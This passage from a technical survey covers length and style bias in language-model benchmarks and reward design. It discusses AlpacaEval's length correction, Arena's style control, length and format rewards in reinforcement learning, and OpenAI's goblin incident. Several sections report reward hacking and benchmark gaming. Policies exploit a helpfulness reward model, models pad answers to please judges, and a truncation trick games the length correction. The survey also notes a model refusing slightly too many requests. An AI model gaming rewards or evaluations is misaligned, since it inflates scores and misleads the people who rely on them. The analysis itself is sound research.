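Much of the evidence for length terms in DPO and for corrected reward models comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark whose main score includes a correction for length. The correction affects models indirectly, because it changes which ones score best and developers tune their models to such scores. Chatbot Arena (now Arena) later applied a similar correction to its users' votes.

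### A benchmark with a language model as judge

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions represent what people asked the public demo of Alpaca, an early open chat model. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two answers in random order and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

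AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the answers but didn't correct for length or style. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that people had shown similar biases in the data the designers analysed. Leaving the biases uncorrected was reasonable for a tool meant to predict human preferences. It became harder to defend once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, because developers could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers further than human readers would probably have allowed.

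Dubois and colleagues changed GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers just by changing the prompt. The win rate was 64.3% when they told the model to answer "with as much detail as possible" and 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

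P(model beats baseline) = σ(a + b × tanh(d / s) + c × g)

- a is the model term, the difference in overall strength between the model and the baseline.
- d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and b is the length coefficient.
- g is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and c measures how differently that difficulty affects the two models.

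The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average σ(a + c × g) over all 805 instructions. Stiennon and colleagues did the same with their summaries in 2020.

As an invented example, suppose a is −0.4, b is 0.9, and the instruction's difficulty term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.9 × tanh(1), or 0.69. The total is then 0.29, which gives a win probability of 57%. Without the length term, the probability is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model goes from beating the baseline to losing to it. Doubling the extra length would raise the win probability only from 57% to 61%.

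The researchers chose these terms so that the corrected score would still behave like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 40% into 60%. The regression can also predict the result between any two models on the leaderboard, although each was compared only with the baseline.

The difficulty values come from a joint fit to all the models on the leaderboard, more than 120 at the time. The other terms come from a separate fit for each model, so a new entry doesn't change older scores. Each model has its own length coefficient, estimated by comparing its answers to different instructions. When researchers corrected reward models for length, pooling answers to different prompts sometimes gave the wrong slope. The difficulty term prevents part of this problem, but it doesn't correct for a model that writes more on the subjects it knows best.

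### Effects on scores and rankings

The length correction made scores much less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Each cell in the table gives the raw win rate, then the length-controlled win rate.

| Model | Concise prompt | No added prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
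| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points from the detailed prompt after the correction. This gain may be length bias that the regression did not remove, or the prompt may have produced better answers.

Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's for the 38 models on both. With length control, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which estimates how easily chance could produce such a gain, gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. Arena voters also tend to favour longer answers, and Arena did not yet correct for this. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the judge overrated length more than voters did, but it doesn't show that length deserves no credit.

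Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally rose in the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, gained 20 places. Most of the models that fell furthest were openly released and trained with RLHF. One Mistral model, whose developers had used DPO and kept the best of 16 samples, averaged 2,616 characters. It fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%.

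Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open developers having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. But it could also have happened without anyone targeting the benchmark, because Singhal and colleagues had already found that ordinary reward models favour length strongly enough to make answers longer.

### Cheating the correction by cutting answers short

A developer who knows the formula can try to exploit it by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the losses then come from very short answers, and nearly all the wins from answers about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributes the losses to shortness, so it predicts that the model would usually win when the length difference is set to zero.

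Dubois and colleagues tested this manipulation on GPT-4's answers, and the length correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added regularization, which penalizes large length coefficients during fitting. As a result, the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only for what remains. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2% and had no noticeable effect on ordinary models.

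The attack wouldn't have helped GPT-4 on the leaderboard, because every version of GPT-4 that Dubois and colleagues list scored at least 30.2% with its full answers. A more likely problem is a model that does something similar by accident, such as giving brief answers to questions it can't answer well. Its losses would also coincide with short answers, so the correction would discount some of them.

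The researchers compared their regression method with two other proposals. One averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones. Its correlation with the Arena was 0.95, and cutting answers short raised its score by 40.8 points. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Cutting answers short raised its score by 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression, but its correlation with the Arena was slightly lower than the regression's, at 0.96.

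### Fixed length rules in other benchmarks

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler rule. Its 1,024 tasks come from real conversations with chatbots, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge rates one answer as much better than, slightly better than or equal to the other. A slight win becomes a tie if the winner is more than K characters longer than the loser. With K at 500, a slightly better answer of 3,000 characters ties with one of 2,400, but a much better answer of that length still wins.

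Lin and colleagues tried several values of K and chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation with Arena ratings. The rule made little difference to the correlation, which was 0.976 with the rule and 0.973 without it across 14 models, and 0.984 either way for the top six. Users of the online leaderboard can set a smaller K if they prefer concise answers, or turn the rule off.

AlpacaEval and WildBench ranked two Llama 3 models in opposite order. The 8B model trained with SimPO, the variant of DPO that averages over tokens, had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 34.4% for the 70B model. On WildBench the 70B model ranked higher. Lin and colleagues attribute AlpacaEval's result to its choice of tasks and the way it prompts the judge, neither of which is corrected by controlling for length.

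A more recent rule, in OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench Professional, penalizes length directly by deducting 0.0000294 points for every character beyond 2,000. *MDIA* (2026), a paper about a medical AI system tested on this benchmark, disputes the idea that shorter answers are better. On its 525 samples, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, because they left out points that the graders were looking for. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71.

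If those averages are from before the deduction, the rule reverses the order of the two longer groups. An answer of 4,500 characters loses about 0.07 and one of 2,500 loses about 0.01, which leaves them at 0.64 and 0.67. The system's developers, who are outside OpenAI, responded to OpenAI's scoring rule by asking the system for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and its average answer fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789 without any training.

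### Style control for human votes

Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their own prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies reward models, although here each AI model has a single strength. In August 2024 the site's researchers added style to the calculation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe four features: the number of tokens, headers, bold elements and lists in each answer. The regression becomes

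P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + sum of (style coefficient × style difference))

The length difference is A's token count minus B's, divided by their sum. Twenty extra tokens give a difference of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. The published ranking then uses only the model strengths, as if the two answers in every pair had the same length and formatting. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this one uses the same style coefficients for every model.

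Controlling for style changed the ranking. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B reached third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features.

The result matched what some observers had seen in individual votes. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reports that, in comparisons between the two models, GPT-4o-mini relied on lists and line breaks while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are usually short, so a correction for length would probably offset part of a loss Claude received for not helping. Li and colleagues mention words associated with refusal as a possible additional style feature.

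In a later post, Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Controlling for these features as well lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. However, very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Controlling for tone takes credit away from models that followed such requests.

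Style control appears to be the default on Arena's text leaderboard. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, however, the site made ordinary Bradley-Terry the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style had different effects there. Arena still publishes data for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also includes style control.

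### Whether longer answers deserve some of their advantage

Dubois and colleagues use reasoning from causal inference. A model can affect the judge's verdict directly, through the quality of its answers, or indirectly, through their length. Setting the length term to zero is supposed to leave only the direct effect. This works only if nothing else influences both length and the verdict. Useful information can influence both, which is also a problem for the earlier corrections to summaries and reward models.

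In the invented example, the length coefficient was 0.9. Suppose that 0.5 of this is bias and 0.4 reflects useful content that longer answers tend to include. Removing only the bias would give a win probability of 48%, compared with 40% from removing the whole coefficient. As with the comparisons used for DPO, we can't tell from the verdicts which correction is right. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with votes, using the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

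Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because of the information it adds. They split an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

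Repeating each of GPT-4's answers three times made them longer without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Asking for broad, unrelated detail also lowered the win rate, but asking for thorough coverage of the question raised it. These tests show that the judge doesn't reward every kind of extra text. They are weaker evidence about ordinary padding, which is harder to spot than an answer that appears three times. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of value, because a false or irrelevant sentence can be just as unpredictable as a useful one.

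As an alternative to the regression, Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval with five sets of baseline answers. The shortest set has answers of up to 200 words, and the longest has answers of 800 to 1,000 words. Each tested answer competes with a baseline answer in the same length range, which removes the need to estimate the result at equal length.

The researchers then had 25 people with expertise in language models compare answers. The table shows win rates for answers written with a concise or a detailed prompt. The last column shows the human win rates against baseline answers of similar length.

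| Tested answers | People, standard baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 11.1% | 25.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 50.8% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 13.2% | 31.0% | 8.6% |
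| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 42.7% | 38.5% | 40.0% |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled scores with people's choices against the standard baseline, find large gaps, and conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the length-controlled score is meant to predict the result when answers are equally long, not what people choose when the lengths differ. The last column comes closest to measuring the equal-length result.

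By this standard, the correction did well on detailed answers, where it was within 4 points of people's choices for all three models and closer than the raw score. It overrated concise answers from Llama and Qwen by about 20 points. A likely reason is that these answers were almost always shorter than the baseline's, so the regression had few examples of equal length and had to extrapolate. The comparison is also imperfect because the length-matched baselines are different answers and may differ in quality.

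Comparing answers of similar length also gives a rough idea of how much DPO's gains depend on longer answers. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of Tülu 2 before and after DPO. For the largest, DPO increased the average answer from 184 words to 267 and raised the ordinary win rate by 8.3 points, compared with 7.0 points against baselines of similar length. For the smallest, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement remained at similar lengths, at least according to the GPT-4 judge.

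### What a ranking measures without the voters' taste for style

Style control on Arena is harder to justify than length control on AlpacaEval, because Arena's votes are themselves human preferences rather than a proxy that could be biased. On a help page updated in March 2026, Arena describes its leaderboards as ranking models by how often people prefer them. With style control, the ranking instead estimates how often people would prefer each model if its answers matched its opponent's in length and formatting, which the answers they saw rarely did.

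Li and colleagues present the correction as a way to see the effects of content and style separately, since for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". They don't claim that the voters were wrong. In their view, a terse, accurate model and a less accurate one with long, attractive answers are each better in a different respect, so there is no single answer to which is better. They accept that the choice of what to control for is "to some extent up to our interpretation". LMArena has since released the site's ranking code as *Arena-Rank*, with an example of style control, so others can control for different things.

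This is a reasonable answer for readers who look at both versions of the ranking. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use might want the uncorrected version, because they will read the chatbot's answers at their actual length. A developer who wants to know which model makes fewer mistakes might prefer the corrected version, although a regression on votes can't separate accuracy from everything else that makes an answer appealing. Many people will see only the default version, so the site's researchers have decided for them which of the voters' reasons count.

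The case for a correction is much stronger when voters would probably agree that the effect is a mistake. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new type of comparison inserted into ordinary chats. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left, a preference few would defend, and that models had an advantage if the same company had produced the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena added a term for each effect to the same regression. The case for correcting for length is weaker, since many voters would defend choosing an answer because it explained more.

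## Format bonuses, word lists and length rewards in recent reinforcement learning

Since 2025, many developers have trained models with verifiable rewards, either with or without a reward model trained on preferences. Hand-written rules about length or format adjust the reward model's score when there is one. Otherwise, the reward includes no preferences learned from comparisons, so any preference about length or wording has to come from the rules or the model's earlier training. In some other runs, a language model grades the answers using written instructions.

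### DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, format and language rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek described two reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained the first, R1-Zero, with GRPO alone, without first giving it example answers to imitate. The reward was

reward = accuracy + format

with equal weights. A program checked accuracy by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running code against tests. The format bonus went to answers that enclosed their reasoning in a pair of tags. DeepSeek's researchers left out reward models at this stage because they had found that policies learn to exploit them in long runs, and because retraining them is expensive.

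Neither term measures length, yet R1-Zero wrote steadily longer answers during training. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers describe the growth in length as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation". But they had capped answers at 32,768 tokens, and they doubled the cap after 8,200 steps. They report that length and accuracy both jumped at that point, so the original cap had been limiting both.

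R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the second model, R1, the researchers started from several thousand example conversations and added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

The language reward was added directly to the other rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 point, mixing in 10% foreign words lowers the total by only 0.1, but GRPO can magnify that difference. Suppose the model writes four correct answers to an easy problem, two with a language reward of 1.0 and two with 0.9. GRPO's scaling within the group gives the consistent answers +1 and the others −1, the same values it would give if two answers were right and two were wrong. When every answer to a problem is correct, or every answer is wrong, hand-written terms such as the language reward alone determine the update.

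The researchers tested the language reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training continued. With it, language consistency stayed stable, maths scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. They accepted the loss because the reward "aligns with human preferences", by which they meant that it made the text more readable. However, they did not measure which version readers preferred in this test.

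R1's training used learned reward models only in the last stage of reinforcement learning. Maths, coding and logic prompts kept their rule-based rewards, while general prompts received a reward model's score plus the format bonus. The researchers trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model, V3. V3 judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also corrected for length in the data, before training the reward model, by keeping the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset.

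The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the researchers used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400. They had seen that training on these rewards for more steps could lead the policy to exploit the helpfulness model. In one run, the helpfulness model's scores kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming contests.

### Length terms beside a preference-trained reward

NVIDIA's developers combined the two kinds of reward differently. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes how they countered that model's lengthening reasoning with group relative length control, which compares each answer's length with the lengths of other answers to the same prompt. Shorter answers gain reward and longer ones lose it, and the adjustments sum to zero within the group. The reasoning and the final answer have separate coefficients.

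Like Arora and Zanette's rule for problems with checkable answers, this avoids penalizing every answer to a prompt that needs a long answer. The developers give a further bonus for conciseness, but only to high-quality answers, so that the policy doesn't learn to write short, poor ones.

The reward model doesn't score the reasoning, so the length term is the only explicit preference about the reasoning's length, and the developers set its strength. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* also combines a preference-trained Skywork model with an adjustment for length relative to the group.

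### A penalty that starts near the cap

Many runs without a reward model use a penalty that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, introduced for maths problems. It has three parts, where L is the maximum length and B is the width of a buffer just below it:

- penalty = 0, if the length is at most L − B
- penalty = (L − B − length) / B, if the length is between L − B and L
- penalty = −1, if the length is over L

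Yu and colleagues set L to 20,480 tokens and B to 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. The answer-checking program gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A correct answer at the limit still scores higher than a short wrong one, whereas OpenAI's 2019 rule gave −1 to any text that missed the length window, whatever its quality. The new penalty does not affect answers below the threshold, so it acts as a softer cap rather than a general preference for brevity.

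The researchers thought that penalizing sound reasoning just because it ran out of space could give the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid, so they first excluded cut-off answers from the update. They later added the penalty, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%, or about one more correct answer on the 30-problem exam. They added their techniques one after another without testing each one alone.

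Other teams had less success with the penalty. In a small test on number puzzles, *VL Norm* (2025) found that it produced the shortest answers of the methods compared and limited exploration and performance. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical model, describes average lengths that fluctuated dramatically during training. It concludes that the penalty stopped excessively long answers but was "too blunt an instrument for nuanced control".

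The formula's effect depends on the token limit and buffer size that each team chooses. *ReSPO* (2026) uses a limit of 8,192 tokens and a buffer of 4,096, so the penalty starts halfway to the limit. An answer of 6,144 tokens loses half a point with these settings and nothing with the original ones. The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the main reward. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) halves the penalty because its task reward runs from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1.

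Some teams combine the length penalty with a strict format rule. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), an answer in the required box earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, while an answer with no box earns −2. A correct solution outside the box therefore scores below a wrong one inside it, partly because the checking program looks for the answer only in the box.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a newer variant, in which the length penalty applies only to answers whose reward is no higher than their group's average. The penalty starts at 32,768 tokens and grows to 0.25 over the next 16,384. An answer of 40,960 tokens therefore loses about 0.125 if its reward is at or below that average, and nothing otherwise. Late in the run, however, the researchers added a small term based on each answer's length relative to its group.

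### A penalty on "wait" and "hmm"

JetBrains, which makes programming software, built an Instruct version of its Mellum 2 model to answer directly and a Thinking version to reason first. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) explain that they trained no reward model because a program could check the answer to every prompt, though their checking system also includes a language model that grades free-form answers. They applied the penalty from Yu and colleagues to answers near the length limit and left answers over the limit out of the update.

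In an early run, the Instruct model started reasoning at length inside its answers, without the tags that mark reasoning in the Thinking version. One maths answer included the line "Wait, let me check online or think again." In response, the developers listed words and phrases that tend to mark this kind of text, including "wait", "actually", "hmm" and "let me think". They multiplied the reward for correct answers containing these terms by a factor below 1. The factor had three levels, and more of the terms meant a larger reduction.

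Near the end of training, maths answers contained an average of 0.6 trigger words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters differed less, at 0.21 compared with 0.75. These figures suggest that answers were also shorter with the penalty, at roughly 2,900 characters instead of 9,700, and that this accounts for much of the difference in trigger words. Other differences between the two runs may also have contributed.

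The developers applied the penalty only to tasks where these words don't belong in the output. They exempted the Thinking version's answers to maths and reasoning tasks, because that version is supposed to check and revise its work before answering. Useful corrections and aimless repetition can contain the same listed words, so penalizing the words there could have discouraged the model from checking its work. Because the two versions were trained separately, a habit learned by one couldn't spread to the other through shared training.

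DeepSeek's researchers had seen the same vocabulary as a sign of progress in a reasoning model. They counted ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in R1-Zero's output and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" became much more common after step 8,000, around the time the researchers doubled the length cap. They described its sudden rise as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink its work. JetBrains considered this habit a fault because it wanted a brief assistant, but in both cases the developers made the judgement themselves.

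### A reference length for instructions

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions for everyday tasks, such as glazing nuts or checking in a car seat at an airport. They extracted 351,162 procedures from web pages and kept 7,000 for a benchmark. The model receives a goal, a list of resources and a required number of steps. A judge then checks the instructions for any critical failure, meaning a fault that would stop a reader from reaching the goal.

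The judge is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to reproduce GPT-5's verdicts. It isn't a reward model trained on human comparisons, although it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 80.5% of 200 test examples. The total reward adds three parts:

- the judge's verdict, 1 for no critical failure and 0 otherwise
- a format check, 1 if the steps have consecutive numbers starting at 1 and match the required count, and 0 otherwise
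- a length reward, which depends on the answer's length divided by that of the reference procedure

The length reward is 1 if the answer is within 20% of the reference length. Outside that range it is

exp(−5 × (|ratio − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8)

For a 100-token reference, a 115-token answer earns the full point, a 150-token answer earns 0.15, and a 200-token answer earns less than 0.01.

The format check probably had little influence once the models followed it reliably, because GRPO cancels a bonus that every answer in a group receives. The length reward had a large effect:

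| Model | Score before training | Trained with length reward | Trained without length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.29 | 43.52 (98 tokens) | 54.41 (130 tokens) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.52 | 48.62 (97 tokens) | 67.00 (149 tokens) |

The scores are the percentage of answers in which the judge found no critical failure. With the length reward, Qwen3-8B's answers matched the average reference length of 97 tokens. Without it, they were 53% longer than the references and scored 18 points higher.

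Chang and colleagues attribute the extra points to length gaming, in which the model writes more because the judge favours longer text. In early experiments, they made procedures wordier while trying not to add information, and the scores could still rise. They describe the runs without the length reward as preliminary.

In the paper's own regression on answers from models before this training, each additional percentage point of length relative to the reference raised Qwen3-8B's odds of passing by about 1.5%, after adjusting for the topic and the number of steps and resources. Over 53 points, that compounds to odds about 2.2 times as high, which would raise a score of 48.62 to about 68. The actual score was 67.00, so the gap is about the size expected from the existing link between length and passing, without any further improvement in the model.

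But as with other corrections for length, that link could partly reflect real quality. One procedure for glazed nuts failed because it omitted the cooking time and whether to leave the lid on, and adding those details would make it longer.

Scoring the longer answers with other judges, or asking people to follow them, would help separate the two explanations. Chang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro re-score the models trained with the length reward, but not the ones trained without it. Qwen3-8B's gain fell from 10.1 points to 8.8 with GPT-5 as the judge and 8.0 with Gemini, so most of the gain remained. Given the rewriting experiment, some of the missing 18 points were probably inflated, but the share is unknown.

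The policy would earn more reward by staying close to the reference length, even if the longer answers passed the judge more often because they gave better procedures. An answer 53% longer than its reference loses 0.87 points of length reward, while the longer answers gained only 0.18 points on average from passing the judge 18 percentage points more often. The reference length also depended on how the references were made. Chang and colleagues had used GPT-4.1 to condense web pages into short lists of steps.

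### Penalizing short answers more than long ones

Some length rules have purposes other than making answers shorter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained Qwen3-8B to imitate particular people in chatbot conversations and Reddit discussions. A large language model compared each imitation with the person's real reply and rated from 1 to 7 how likely the imitation was to be the real one. The reward rose with the rating but was capped at a rating of 5, because the researchers didn't want replies that seemed more human than the real ones.

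They also penalized replies that were much shorter or longer than the real one. With r as the ratio of the two lengths, the penalty is

penalty = a × (shortfall below the minimum ratio / minimum ratio) + b × (excess above the maximum ratio / maximum ratio)

up to a fixed cap.

| Setting | Ratios without penalty | a (too short) | b (too long) | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
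| Chat | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

On Reddit, a reply half as long as the real one loses 0.17, about as much as one point on the judge's scale, and a reply twice as long loses 0.12. In chat, the losses are 0.07 and 0.09. The longer reply loses slightly more there, despite the lower weight, because half the real length is only just outside the allowed range for chat, while double the length is well outside it.

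Wang and colleagues chose these values after looking at the model's output before reinforcement learning. They don't explain the higher weight on short replies, but the model may have tended to write too little. A general assistant trained with a reward that favours length would need the opposite correction. The target is easier to defend than most because it is the length a particular person chose, although the same person could reasonably have written more or less.

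Length also entered the reward through the judge, which was instructed to treat length as part of a person's style. In a human test, participants picked the model's reply as the real one 57% of the time in chat and 50% on Reddit. The researchers didn't report a version without the length penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed to these results.

### How a style reward spread goblins through ChatGPT

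A reward for style can have unintended effects. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, OpenAI's staff noticed that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins and gremlins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports an increase of 175% for "goblin" and 52% for "gremlin". The pattern became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and the staff traced it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could select.

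The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of all other responses. Its instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To look for other causes, the staff compared answers to the same training task with and without the two words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with those words.

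OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of the creatures increased in those samples, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred beyond the Nerdy personality. It also said the habit could reinforce itself, because the model's own answers, some of which mentioned goblins, became examples for later supervised training. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many of these examples, and that model mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

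OpenAI didn't explain how it calculated the reward. It was probably a graded judgement of style rather than a fixed rule about words, because OpenAI said it had favoured creature metaphors "unknowingly" and described a tendency to score them higher. A bonus for the word "goblin" would have been easy to find in the code and would have raised scores in every dataset. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the grader was a model trained on human preferences or a language model following instructions.

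The word list for Mellum 2 was cruder than OpenAI's style reward, but its developers could read it and decide where it should apply. OpenAI had to infer what its reward favoured by looking at the answers it scored. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its coding tool. Choosing which words to look for still took some judgement, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

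## What a length penalty changes besides length

Like OpenAI's style reward, a length penalty can unintentionally change other behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chat model with and without a penalty. With the stronger penalty, the model wrote shorter answers but also stated more confidence and got more factual questions wrong. They call this reward bias substitution, where a correction removes one bias from the reward and training then exploits another feature.

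### Shorter answers and more wrong ones

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Lamparth and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They set β to 0.02, sampled four answers to each prompt and capped answers at 256 tokens. The reward was

R = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

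They tried λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value.

The researchers then gave every model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1,000 open factual questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, each model also gave a probability that its answer was right. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the TriviaQA answers.

AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

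| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The changes in the last four rows were all statistically significant with λ at 8, and at or near the threshold of significance with λ at 4.

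The main harm was lower accuracy, although the paper emphasizes overconfidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and 0.15 of that increase came from lower accuracy rather than higher stated confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy with λ at 8 is 29% to 52%. A sample of 1,000 questions would explain only about 3 points in either direction, so the four runs must have differed a lot.

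There was also little length bias to correct. Without a penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, although the 256-token cap may have limited the increase. A λ of 4 brought answers back to about their original length. The clear harm appeared at a λ of 8, which made answers 11% shorter than before training.

### Why the runs without a penalty matter

Without the runs at λ = 0, RLHF itself would be the obvious explanation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes instruction tuning and RLHF as harmful to calibration even when accuracy improves. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 before and after PPO or DPO. The ratings varied less after this training and were mostly near the top of the scale.

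In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, however, the runs without a penalty left confidence, calibration and TriviaQA accuracy about where they had started. The penalty was the only planned difference from the other runs, so it very probably caused the change in them. This doesn't show that RLHF in general leaves these measures unchanged, because the runs were short and the starting model had already been through its developer's instruction tuning.

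### Why shorter answers might sound surer

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because models tend to write more when they are unsure, adding hedges and qualifications. They also suggest that reward models tend to treat confidence as a sign of quality, so the learned score does not offset the penalty's effect on hedging.

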